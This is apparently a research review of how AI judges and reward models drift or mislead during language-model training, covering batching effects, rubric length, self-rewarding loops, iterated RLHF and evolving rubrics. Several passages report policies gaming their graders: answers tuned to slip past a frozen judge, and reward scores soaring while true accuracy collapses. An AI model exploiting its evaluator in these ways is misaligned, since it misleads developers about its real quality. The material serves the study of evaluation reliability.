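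A small influence on the scores can change many decisions. Suppose an item passes if an underlying score is above a threshold, the scores follow a normal distribution, and half of all items pass. If the surrounding text accounts for a share $D$ of the variance in the scores, the share of decisions that differ between two random groupings is

$$\frac{\arccos(1-D)}{\pi}$$

About 4.5% of decisions change when $D$ is 1%, and about 14% change when it is 10%. Most of these changes affect borderline items, and they go in both directions, so a check of average accuracy can miss them. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, scores given in batches agreed with human labels almost as well as scores given one at a time.

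Random regrouping mostly adds noise, which averages out over thousands of outputs, but switching from single to batched grading can shift the average. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when it graded them one at a time and 31% when it graded them in batches. A developer who made that switch between two rounds would see the share of outputs flagged as harmful fall by more than a third, even if the policy hadn't changed.

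Hiding the earlier verdicts wouldn't solve the problem, because the earlier texts also affect the judge's decisions. The researchers stopped the judge just before it graded a chosen item and edited what it had in view. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of the decisions on harm and student answers, and replacing the texts changed 9% to 26%. Grading each batch in nine different orders and taking the majority vote required nine times as much grading and still left more than half of the differences between groupings.

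Grading one output per prompt removes the influence of the other outputs and need not cost much more, because many providers charge about a tenth of the normal price for instructions they have stored from an earlier call. If the instructions take 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for) and each output takes 300, then with this discount, grading an output alone costs as much as 500 input tokens at the normal price, compared with 308 per output in a batch of 25. Without the discount, grading it alone would cost 2,300.

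Some judges are less sensitive to context than these results might suggest. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that most safety judges kept most of their verdicts whatever context the researchers added. The verdicts that changed tended to involve texts with rarer words. Most decisions in the batching results also stayed the same.

### Do good neighbours make an output look worse?

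When a policy improves, all of an output's neighbours get better, and random groupings can't show the effect of that. The nearest test comes from search engines, where judges rate how relevant a passage is to a query. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, took passages that human assessors had rated 2 on a scale from 0 to 3 and placed them after four or eight other passages, either all irrelevant (rated 0) or all highly relevant (rated 3).

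GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smaller Llama 2 model gave the same passages lower scores when those passages came after highly relevant ones. Earlier research had found this contrast effect in human assessors. The larger Llama 2 model did the same in the shortest batches, but it showed no clear difference in longer ones and a slight reverse effect in the longest. If current judges show the same contrast effect when they grade a policy's outputs in batches, they will become stricter as the policy improves, and its scores will understate its progress.

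A follow-up, *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether giving the judge a personality would weaken the effect. An agreeable personality reduced it in all eight test set-ups with both Llama 3 models, but in none with GPT-3.5. None of the ten personalities worked in every set-up for all three models, and the study didn't measure whether the judgments became more accurate.

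A judge's own earlier verdicts may also influence its later ones. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) gave 12 models a conversation in which 90% of the previous answers were "yes", or 90% were "no", and then asked about a new item, such as a piece of code, a comment or a meal. The history shifted the answers by about five percentage points on average. Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty, and the effect was about twice as large on items the model was unsure about.

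The direction of this shift is uncertain. Temkit describes it as conformity, with a run of "no" answers making another "no" more likely. But under the formula given for the bias score, the negative average means the models moved away from their earlier answers. Conformity would make a judge more lenient as passes became common, which could offset a contrast effect, whereas moving away from earlier answers would add to that effect. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's accept-or-reject ratings depended on the previous rating, so the order within a batch can also matter.

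### The missing test of rare failures

In Levari and colleagues' experiments, people widened their idea of a bad case when bad cases became rare. No published study appears to have tested this effect in a language model. Albrecht and Spektor's tiny network tended toward the opposite effect, but it learned from labelled examples, whereas a judge with frozen weights could change its verdicts only through its prompt.

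One explanation of the human effect, range-frequency theory, suggests how that could happen. According to the theory, which Albrecht and Spektor discuss, people judge a case partly by where it falls between the worst and best recent cases and by its rank among them. A correct but clumsy answer would rank near the middle if half of the recent answers were wrong, and near the bottom if nearly all of them were good. An AI judge that grades many outputs in one conversation has the earlier ones in its context, so it could make the same comparisons.

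*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) is a closer test, but its results also go in the opposite direction. The researchers varied the share of harmful sentences in long texts and asked language models to find them. As harmful sentences became rarer, the models caught a smaller share of them. The models also flagged more sentences when they saw each one alone. But they may have overlooked a few sentences in a long text without changing what they counted as harmful.

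A researcher could test this by adapting the dot experiment. People would sort a large set of outputs into clearly bad, borderline and clearly good. In each conversation, a frozen judge would then pass or fail 200 of them, with its earlier verdicts in view and no feedback. The share of bad outputs would stay at 50% in half of the conversations and fall in steps to 6% in the rest.

Every conversation would end with the same 20 outputs in the same order, ten of them borderline, so contrast with the immediate neighbours couldn't explain a difference in the verdicts on the borderline ones. If the judge failed more of these after bad outputs had become rare, its idea of a bad output would have widened. If it failed fewer, it would have become more lenient, like the small network. The researcher would need many conversations with different earlier outputs, since a single conversation could be unusual.

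Two variations would help explain the result. Removing the earlier verdicts but keeping the texts would show whether the judge was responding to its own answers. Revealing the correct label after each verdict would show whether feedback reverses the effect, as it did for the people in Lyu's experiments.

### When the rubric gets longer

The rubric in a judge's prompt can also grow to dozens of rules if a developer adds a few in each of ten rounds. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that judges apply a rule more leniently when it appears alongside many others.

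Six AI judges, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, checked 500 conversations against a simplified version of 57 rules that OpenAI has published for its models' behaviour. They checked each conversation against each rule alone and against all 57 together. Depending on the judge, the results differed by a statistically significant amount for 65% to 79% of the rules, and in almost all of these cases the judge was more lenient when given the full set. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but none when given all 57 rules.

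Many of the largest shifts involved style, such as being concise or warm. But all six judges also became more lenient about a rule against pursuing goals nobody had given the model.

Liao and colleagues also measured how often a judge's verdict on a whole set of rules contradicted its verdicts on the rules checked separately. A judge that finds any rule broken should also find the set broken. Contradictions occurred in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and in 40% to 80% with all 57. Some of that increase would occur even if the extra rules didn't change how the judge read each one, because each separate check is another chance to report a violation by mistake. If each check had a 1% chance of such a mistake, at least one would occur 2% of the time with two rules and 44% of the time with 57. The rule-by-rule comparison is therefore better evidence of leniency than the increase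 in contradictions.

Leniency isn't always a mistake, because one rule can reasonably affect how another applies. In an example from Liao and colleagues, a person who felt "a bit buzzed" asked whether to take over driving from someone much drunker, and the chatbot said yes. GPT-OSS-120B found a violation when it was given only the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour, but judged that the reply encouraged safety when it was given all 57 rules. Neither verdict is obviously right, since pulling over and calling someone would have been safer. OpenAI's rules come with no official answers for such cases, so the study shows that the standard shifted but not which version was better.

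Making the judge write a verdict on every rule before its overall verdict reduced contradictions for three judges and increased them for two. Training a judge to be consistent helped, as did rewriting the rules to make their interactions explicit. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that reversing the order of a set of rating questions changed how strict AI raters were.

Adding rules to make a judge stricter may therefore cause it to let through faults it used to catch. Checking each rule in a separate prompt prevents the new rules from changing how the judge applies the old ones, but it costs more, and each extra check adds a chance of a false alarm. A cheaper compromise is to keep the original rubric unchanged in one prompt and put the new rules in another.

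## What happens when the judge is retrained along with the policy?

A frozen judge becomes less accurate as the policy improves, and retraining it on newer outputs can recover much of the lost accuracy, as Singh and colleagues found for mathematics judges. But the retrained judge may grade an identical output differently. How the grades change depends largely on where the new training data comes from. The model can produce the data by judging its own outputs, or the developer can collect new outside labels in every round.

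### A model that grades its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained a single model to act as both policy and judge. They started with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. They then ran two rounds of self-grading, each with four steps:

1. The model writes four answers to each new prompt.
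2. The same model grades each answer out of 5, using a rubric that adds points for qualities such as relevance, clarity and expertise. It grades each answer three times, and the average becomes the answer's score.
3. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt form a preference pair. If their scores are equal, the researchers discard the pair.
4. An algorithm called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the model on the pairs, making the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones.

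The updated model then writes and grades the answers for the next round.

The model became slightly better at grading, even though these rounds added no new examples of it. On held-out prompts, its scores put two answers in the same order as human rankings 78.7% of the time before self-grading, 80.4% after one round and 81.7% after two. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this happened because the model was getting better at following instructions in general, including instructions to grade.

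The gain was less steady at the top of the scale. Among answers the judge gave a perfect 5, the share that humans had ranked best for their prompt rose from 41.5% to 44.3% after one round, then fell to 43.2% after the second. These changes are small, and all of these measures concern the order of the answers, so they can't show whether the average grade rose.

The answers also improved, according to GPT-4 and the researchers' own blind comparisons on 50 prompts. But the answers more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and both AI judges and people tend to favour longer answers, so length may explain some of the apparent improvement.

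### Adding a judge of judgements

That loop doesn't directly train the model's grading. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role, the meta-judge, which compares two judgements of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. The same model, initially the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, plays all three roles.

In each round, the model first acts as the policy (the "actor" in the paper) and writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts. It then acts as the judge and judges each answer 11 times, giving some reasoning and a score out of 5 each time. The average scores determine the preference pairs for training the policy, much as in the earlier method, except that the researchers choose a shorter answer when several have similar scores.

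To train the judge, the researchers picked, for each prompt, the answer whose 11 scores varied most. They gave the meta-judge that answer, the rubric and two of the judgements at a time, in both orders. They then ranked the judgements by applying a rating formula like the one used for chess players to the meta-judge's verdicts. Training on the best and worst judgements as a preference pair made the model more likely to grade the way the best one did. The researchers trained the judge this way in the first two of four rounds, and trained only the policy in the last two.

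With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same set-up without a meta-judge reached 35.5%.

### Higher marks for the same answers

To test how the judge's scoring had changed, the researchers had the original Llama 3 model write seven answers to each prompt in a set, and had the judge from each stage of training grade them. The average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 after two rounds. The answers came from a model that had not changed, so the whole rise came from changes in the judge. A developer who charted the policy's average score would have seen it rise by about 0.6 points even if the policy had not improved.

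The average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left little room for the scores to reflect later improvements.

The cause seems to be the meta-judge. When two judgements gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Suppose the judge gives an answer a 4 six times and a 5 five times. If the meta-judge favours the higher score, it picks a judgement with a 5, and training makes a 5 more likely next time. If the answer deserved a 4, there is no outside label to correct the error. The meta-judge is the same model as the judge, so this training changes it too.

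Some of the original 63% may have been justified, for example if low scores came more often from careless reading of the answer. That can hardly explain 98%, which would require the lower score to be almost never accurate. The meta-judge had also begun to favour whichever judgement came first. When two judgements gave equal scores, it chose the first 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second. By then, its verdicts depended mostly on score and order, and little on the reasoning it was supposed to assess.

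### Did the judge still rank answers well?

A judge can become more lenient without ranking answers any worse. If three answers used to score 3.6, 4.1 and 4.6 and now score 4.6, 4.75 and 4.9, their order is the same, and a method that pairs the highest with the lowest will choose the same pair. But the gap between those two has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.3, so random variation in the scores is more likely to reverse their order.

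Similarly, the trained judge began to give scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric asked for whole numbers. This let it distinguish between good answers in the narrow range it still used.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports three measures of how well the judge ranked answers. The first checked whether the judge's scores agreed with GPT-4's choice of the better of two answers. In the second, GPT-4 chose the better of the judge's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers out of seven. The third compared the judge's scores with human rankings of answers that people had written.

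| Agreement with | Before round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, on pairs that GPT-4 had labelled | 51.5% | 56.5% | 55.1% | 58.6% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4, on the judge's own best and worst | 61.7% | 60.1% | 61.6% | 63.4% | 64.5% |
| Human rankings | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |

Agreement with GPT-4 ended modestly higher than it began on both measures, while the scores became much more generous. The first measure uses only 170 pairs, so differences of a few points could be chance. Training the original Llama 3 model on examples of grading had also lowered its agreement on that measure from 56.0% to 51.5%, and most of the later rise only made up for that loss. On the second measure, the version without a meta-judge reached 64.4% after four rounds, almost the same as the 64.5% with one.

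The judge's agreement with humans peaked after the second round, then fell back to roughly where it had started. The researchers think this happened because the model trained on its own answers, which had become less like the human-written answers in the test. The fall came after they had stopped training the judge directly, so when one model is both policy and judge, training only the policy can also change how it grades.

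These results don't show that greater leniency is harmless. The researchers list score saturation as a limitation of the method, because further improvements became hard to detect as the policy's answers approached the maximum score. They also attribute the lack of further progress in the third round to the meta-judge's preference for the first judgement.

### Checking the judge against itself

Later methods are designed to make self-grading more reliable without outside labels. They identify preference pairs that the model judges inconsistently, and give those pairs less weight or leave them out.

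*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) compares the current model's ranking of the answers with the previous round's. If the rankings match, the model trains on the preference as usual. If they conflict, training treats the preference as uncertain and pushes the model less strongly towards either answer. The method addresses a problem the researchers saw in models with about 7 billion parameters, where the gains from self-rewarding sometimes faded after several rounds. They suspect that ranking errors build up, partly because the model has to pick a winner even when two answers are equally good.

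Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, instead compare two ways of getting a preference from the same model. One is to ask the model to judge the answers. The other uses the probabilities it gives to them. DPO implies a reward for each answer, which depends on how much more probable the answer is under the trained model than under a reference model:

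$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the trained and reference models, and $\beta$ sets the scale. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with ordinary self-rewarding, the two methods disagreed on about half of the pairs in every round, as often as they would if both chose at random.

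The same study shows how self-grading can produce an apparent improvement. Over three rounds of self-rewarding with a stronger version of the model, the ordinary win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, while the answers grew to almost twice their original length. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round and then fell to 24.0%.

Zhou and colleagues trained the two methods to agree, used only the pairs on which both methods agreed, and added a penalty for length. The length-adjusted win rate then rose from 22.1% to 35.0%. The model's preferences also matched the correct labels in a standard test of reward models more often than after ordinary self-rewarding.

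Both parts of the method seem to contribute. In a test on the weaker Mistral model, the full method raised the length-adjusted win rate by 6.4 points in the third round. Leaving out the training for agreement reduced this gain by 2.2 points, and leaving out the DPO training on agreed pairs reduced it by 2.5. But the model had already gone through two rounds of the full method, so it may have kept some of the benefit.

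Both approaches can detect errors that vary between rounds or between ways of asking, but not errors that the model makes every time. They would also miss a uniform rise in scores, because they compare preferences and ignore the level of the grades.

### What the theorems guarantee

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor starting model. The meaning of this result depends on their definition of the reward, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its own answer:

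$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the model in round $t$. An answer gets a high reward if the model was already likely to give it. The model writes no judgement and uses no rubric. The paper's "optimal" answer, $y_t^*(x)$, is the model's most likely answer to prompt $x$.

The main theorem concerns how often the final model gives its own most likely answer a probability of no more than $1-\delta$, for a small $\delta$ such as 0.1. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, this share of prompts is at most

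$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{-(T-1)/2}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of examples in each round and $T$ is the number of rounds. The number $\kappa_0$ is large if the starting model is unsure of its answers. It appears only in the second term, which shrinks exponentially with more rounds, so the effect of a poor start soon disappears.

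The theorem therefore guarantees that the model will become confident, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia 60% of the time and Canberra 40% of the time. If the penalty for moving away from the previous model has a weight of 1, each ideal update squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. The probability of Sydney, the wrong answer, rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, which meets the theorem's definition of success.

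Greater confidence helps if the model's most likely answer is usually correct. A model whose most likely answer is right on 80% of questions, but which answers correctly only 60% of the time, could reach 80% by always giving its most likely answer. Fu and colleagues also cite experiments in which this kind of reward outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks. They acknowledge that the early rounds make the model consistent with itself and don't aim to match an outside preference.

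The theorem also assumes that the kind of model being trained can represent the ideal result of each update. It further assumes that, on every prompt and in every round, the most likely answer has at least some minimum probability $c$ and leads the runner-up by some margin $\gamma$.

The minimum probability is hard to meet for long answers. If a model gives each of 100 words in its most likely answer a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.003%. The first term in the brackets, $1/\sqrt{nc}$, is then almost $200/\sqrt{n}$, and the bound is informative only if $n$ is very large. Self-rewarding with written grades also uses a different reward, so the theorem can't show that the judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* would keep its standard.

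### When the model accepts its own mistakes

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026) tested self-grading on school mathematics problems, where a program could check every answer. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote answers and accepted or rejected each one without seeing the correct answer. It was then trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low.

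Over two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of answers that were correct stayed at about 20%.

Unlike in the meta-judge experiment, the inflation here appeared even with a frozen judge. On a sample of 128 problems, a frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 89% after. This is a case of growing judge error, because training had taught the policy to make mistakes that this judge was less likely to catch. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training, with a Llama judge rising from 48% to 57% and a Gemma judge from 76% to 92%.

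A control run shows that the source of the reward caused the inflation. When Chenyu Zhou kept the same training method and data but rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy barely changed.

The effect is largest when a model is often wrong, because the judge can only overrate wrong answers. If 20% of answers are correct, the acceptance rate can exceed accuracy by up to 80 points. When the Qwen3 models could write out their reasoning and solved 76% to 88% of the problems, the gap after training was only about 9 to 13 points. The main result therefore comes from an artificial situation, but a policy that moves on to much harder tasks could also be wrong most of the time.

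Self-grading worked much better when the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's. It then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was told to solve the problem as part of checking a proposed answer. When this method supplied the training reward, the judge kept rejecting wrong answers throughout training. The method suits problems with one short final answer that the judge can solve itself. Two good essays on the same topic won't match, so a judge can't grade an essay by writing its own and comparing them.

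### Retraining on fresh outside labels

The alternative is to collect new labels for the latest policy's outputs in each round and retrain the reward model on them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether this prevents over-optimisation, the decline in true quality that Gao and colleagues observed with a fixed reward model. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

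The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In place of human raters, a reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the training data and measured the policy's true quality. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and the large model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new small reward model and optimised a policy against it.

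In the first round, true quality collapsed once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, it no longer collapsed if the policy restarted from the original model each round. The scores of the small and large reward models also moved closer together. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

The researchers compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

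- **Labels:** Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked best. Using only the newest labels, or a sample of the same size from all rounds, gave smaller gains.
- **Reward models:** Averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, or averaging their weights, was no better than using the latest one when the models were small. With the larger reward models, combining their scores came close to the results from pooling all the labels.
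- **Policy:** Restarting from the original policy in every round was the most reliable choice. A policy that continued from the previous round could carry its bad habits forward. In one set-up, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered.

Pooling probably worked best because it gave the reward model more data. By the fourth round, the pooled set was four times as large as the newest set. A mixed sample the size of the newest set did only slightly better than the newest set itself, so the amount of data seems to matter more than the mixture of old and new outputs. Pooling needs no extra labels, but each round of reward-model training takes longer than the last.

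The experiment is reassuring about retraining with good labels, but its labeller was a large, frozen reward model, whose standard never drifts. A group of human raters may become stricter or more lenient between rounds. The same model also measured the final quality, so the experiment couldn't detect any flaws in the labeller that the policy learned to exploit. All of the models, including the large one, are tiny by current standards.

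### Updating the judge while the policy trains

Developers can also update the judge continuously instead of waiting for the end of a round. *Cooper* (2025) compares this approach with using a frozen reward model on mathematics problems. With the frozen model, the policy's test accuracy fell from 58% to below 52% around training step 120, while its training reward jumped to nearly the maximum of 1.0. When the researchers updated the reward model along with the policy, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%.

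The final accuracy is almost the same as the frozen run's accuracy before it collapsed. In this comparison, updating the judge mainly prevented a loss, and stopping the frozen run before the collapse would have achieved nearly as much. But a developer who watched only the reward would have mistaken the collapse for a breakthrough, so stopping in time requires outside labels.

*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) applies the idea to a judge that criticises a policy's first attempt at a task before the policy tries again. Second attempts improved more with criticism than without it, and this advantage was larger late in training. The judge's criticism might have improved, or the policy might have become better at using it. To separate the two, researchers would also need to test the late policy with criticism from an early version of the judge.

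A judge that is continuously updated still needs outside information. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which rewards generated entirely by a model often failed to produce a reliable judge without human preference data. It also warns that a policy and a judge that adapt to each other can settle on a new form of exploitation that is harder to see. A stable reward during joint training is therefore weak evidence that the judge has kept its standard.

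### Why successive reward models have no common zero

Even with perfect labels, rewards from successive reward models may not be comparable, which makes progress hard to chart. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts the same preferences when a constant is added to every reward, so each newly trained reward model can have a different zero point. In their experiments, Wolf and colleagues randomly initialised the final layer of every reward model, so chance could affect where the zero ended up.

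Suppose two successive reward models score an old and a new answer to the same prompt.

| | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Old answer | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| New answer | 2.0 | 5.0 |

Both reward models predict that a rater would prefer the new answer 73% of the time, so they agree on the size of the improvement. But if a developer scores each answer with the reward model from its own round, the score rises from 1.0 to 5.0, and three of those four points come from the shift in the reward model's zero point.

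The different zero points don't affect training within a round, since every output's score shifts by the same amount. They can matter when a developer combines reward models. Averaging the two models' scores is safe, because it also shifts every output's score by the same amount. Some developers take the lower of the two scores as a precaution, but here that would always be the first model's score, so the second model would have no effect.

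Wolf and colleagues rescale the rewards to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 before comparing two reward models. This removes differences in both the zero point and the spread, but it works only if both reward models score the same outputs. If a developer rescaled each round's rewards using that round's own outputs, the average would be 0 in every round, even if the policy had improved.

A single reward model trained on the labels from all rounds scores every round's answers from the same zero point, but its scores may still misstate how much the policy has improved. In the iterated RLHF experiment, both answers in each pair came from the same round's policy, so raters never directly compared an early answer with a late one. A developer could fill this gap by having the raters compare some old answers with new answers to the same prompts.

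## Should the grading criteria get harder as the policy improves?

A developer can also leave the judge's weights alone and change the rubric it applies. Several recent methods do this during training, usually by having a language model read the policy's latest outputs and write criteria for whatever the current rubric misses. The new criteria can give the policy something to learn again. But changing the rubric also changes the judge, so scores from before and after the change don't mean the same thing.

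### Criteria with nothing left to teach

A criterion that every answer meets has no effect on training under GRPO, even if the answers still differ in quality. If every travel itinerary meets all the criteria in a rubric but some leave no time for lunch, training can't favour the better ones until the rubric includes a criterion about time for lunch.

This kind of saturation is common. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained a model with a method they call RACE and found that all eight scores were identical in 24.5% of groups. In 95.5% of those groups, every score was at least 0.8 out of 1, so the scores usually matched because all the answers did well under the rubric.

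In their survey of rubrics, Chen, Han and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for generating criteria dynamically. They cite a proof that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, there is some true measure of quality that the criteria don't predict at all. Saturation is a better reason to change the criteria, because the proof doesn't show that this measure is the one a developer cares about, and a rubric that changes every round is still finite in each round.

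### Scores that no longer compare

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. The average answer meets five of them in round one, for a score of 0.5, and nine in round five, for a score of 0.9. The developer then replaces six criteria that every answer meets with six harder ones, of which the average answer meets two. The score falls back to 0.5. A chart would show no progress since round one, although the answers now meet nearly twice as many of the original criteria. Scores can also rise when the answers haven't improved, if a model that rewrites the rubric replaces hard criteria with easy ones.

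Chen, Han and colleagues warn that when rubrics change continuously, apparent progress may come from the changed standard rather than a more capable model. They consider the problem worst in long training runs that alternate between changing the rubric and changing the policy. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* adds that updating the rubric and policy together risks feedback loops and drifting criteria.

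In RACE, the share of groups in which every answer scored at least 0.8 was 74.4% near the start of training and 75.8% near the end. Because the criteria changed in between, these figures can't show whether the answers improved.

Dropping a criterion may also let the policy regress. If "gives a source for each claim" is removed from the rubric because every answer now does it, training no longer penalises an answer that leaves a claim unsourced.

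### How DR Tulu renews its criteria

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, describe a method they first released in November 2025. They used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes long answers with citations. The training covered about 9,000 questions, each with its own rubric:

1. Before training, a search program looks up the question, and GPT-4.1 writes some initial criteria based on the documents it finds. These stay in the rubric throughout training. (About 4,000 of the questions came with ready-made criteria, which the researchers used instead.)
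2. At each training step, the policy researches the question several times and writes several answers.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the answers, the material the policy found and the existing criteria, then writes new criteria. Positive ones reward a strength or a relevant fact that the rubric doesn't yet cover. Negative ones penalise a bad habit, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look precise.
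4. GPT-4.1-mini gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the main part of the reward.
5. The program deletes any of the added criteria on which all the answers scored the same. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps only the top few.

GPT-4.1 can write useful new criteria partly because it has access to what all the attempts found. If one search finds an important trial that the others missed, citing that trial can become a criterion for every answer.

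Suppose the policy has written four answers to the question of whether vitamin D supplements prevent fractures, and the rubric has room for one more criterion.

| Added criterion | Scores | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the dose | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | Deleted |
| Cites the largest trial | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | Kept |
| Explains why trials disagree | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.22 | Dropped for lack of room |
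| Covers care-home residents separately | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Deleted |

The ranking favours criteria that about half of the answers meet, so the rubric gets harder at roughly the pace of the policy. But the ranking can also drop the criteria that matter most. For example, explaining why trials disagree may be a better sign of a good answer than citing the largest trial, and every answer may be missing a needed section on care-home residents. GPT-4.1 can propose either criterion again later.

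The limit on added criteria keeps the rubric short. This is useful because judges tend to apply a rule more leniently when it is one of many, as Liao and colleagues found.

### Deciding that a criterion is spent

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces fewer criteria. Its policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, writes eight video scripts for each request. A criterion can be replaced only if all eight scripts get full marks on it. Criteria that every script fails stay in the rubric, because they may describe something the policy still has to learn. GPT-5.4 writes up to three replacements at a time, each worth as many points as the criterion it replaces. The judge then grades the same eight scripts on the new criteria before the policy learns from the scripts.

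When one user asked for a ghost story, all eight scripts got full marks for including the requested elements. GPT-5.4 replaced that criterion with one about whether the events made sense. One script kept full marks because its ending explained the earlier clues. Another got zero because it revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

The share of original criteria that had reached full marks at least once grew during training, and grew faster towards the end. In the most successful version of the method, the rubric changed for 31% of the groups of scripts (3,336 of about 10,700). In a fifth of those cases, all eight scripts immediately got full marks on the replacement criteria too. The extra work increased calls to the judge and GPT-5.4 by only 7.8%.

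Eight scripts may be too few to show that a criterion no longer distinguishes between scripts. In 13.2% of cases, checking only four of the eight scores would have led to the wrong conclusion that every script had full marks. With six scores, the figure was 4.7%.

They also checked whether the policy forgot what it was no longer rewarded for. They had it write new scripts and graded them on the removed criteria. Halfway through training, 86.6% of the scripts got full marks on the old criteria, and at the end 90.4% did. The figure had been 100% when the criteria were replaced, but this was partly luck, since the method removes a criterion only when all eight scripts happen to meet it. New scripts would have done slightly worse even if the policy hadn't changed. The later rise suggests the policy wasn't forgetting much, at least over a short training run.

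RACE addresses the separate problem that eight answers can also get the same score because they are nearly identical. When the scores in a group are very close, the method checks how much wording the answers share and how similar their meanings are. If they are near copies, it skips the group. If they differ, it treats the rubric as having failed and stores the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. Once high, nearly identical scores persist across many groups, it pauses the policy's training and uses the stored pairs to train the model to write better rubrics.

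This check can still wrongly flag a rubric when two answers take different approaches but are equally good. Those answers should get the same score, and a new criterion that separates them would have to reward something that doesn't matter.

### What keeps a new criterion honest?

All of these methods look for criteria that produce different scores, but a criterion can do that without measuring quality. "Uses at least three headings" might split eight answers four and four, which is the widest possible spread for a yes-or-no criterion. Training on that criterion would teach the policy to add headings. So there needs to be separate evidence that a new criterion measures quality.

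*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* tests grading criteria against checked answers. One model solves problems and also proposes criteria for good reasoning. A criterion counts only if some attempts meet it and others don't, and if meeting it correlates above 0.2 with getting the right answer. The model also earns a reward based on the share of its criteria that pass.

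Suppose four of eight attempts are correct. If three correct attempts and one wrong attempt meet a criterion, its correlation with correctness is 0.5 and it counts, but if two of each meet it, the correlation is zero and it doesn't. With so few attempts, some useless criteria will count too. A criterion that four of the eight attempts meet at random has a 24% chance of counting. The larger limitation is that the method needs an answer key, which open-ended tasks don't have.

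Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, use existing rubrics as the anchor. They trained a policy on medical questions from HealthBench, a test for which doctors wrote the grading criteria. At every training step, a second model, built on the same base model as the policy, writes new rubrics. It earns four equally weighted rewards:

- for spreading out the answers' scores
- for covering different aspects of quality
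- for resembling the doctors' criteria
- for helping the policy revise its answers so that they score higher under the doctors' criteria

The researchers also tried the method without the doctors' criteria. They dropped the third reward and used the newly written rubric itself to measure improvement for the fourth. This change makes it easy to reward a poor criterion. For example, "Ends by advising the reader to see a doctor" would separate answers that do so from those that don't, and any answer can be revised to meet it.

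The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model. RaR-Medicine is another set of medical questions, and FollowBench tests whether a model can follow several detailed instructions at once.

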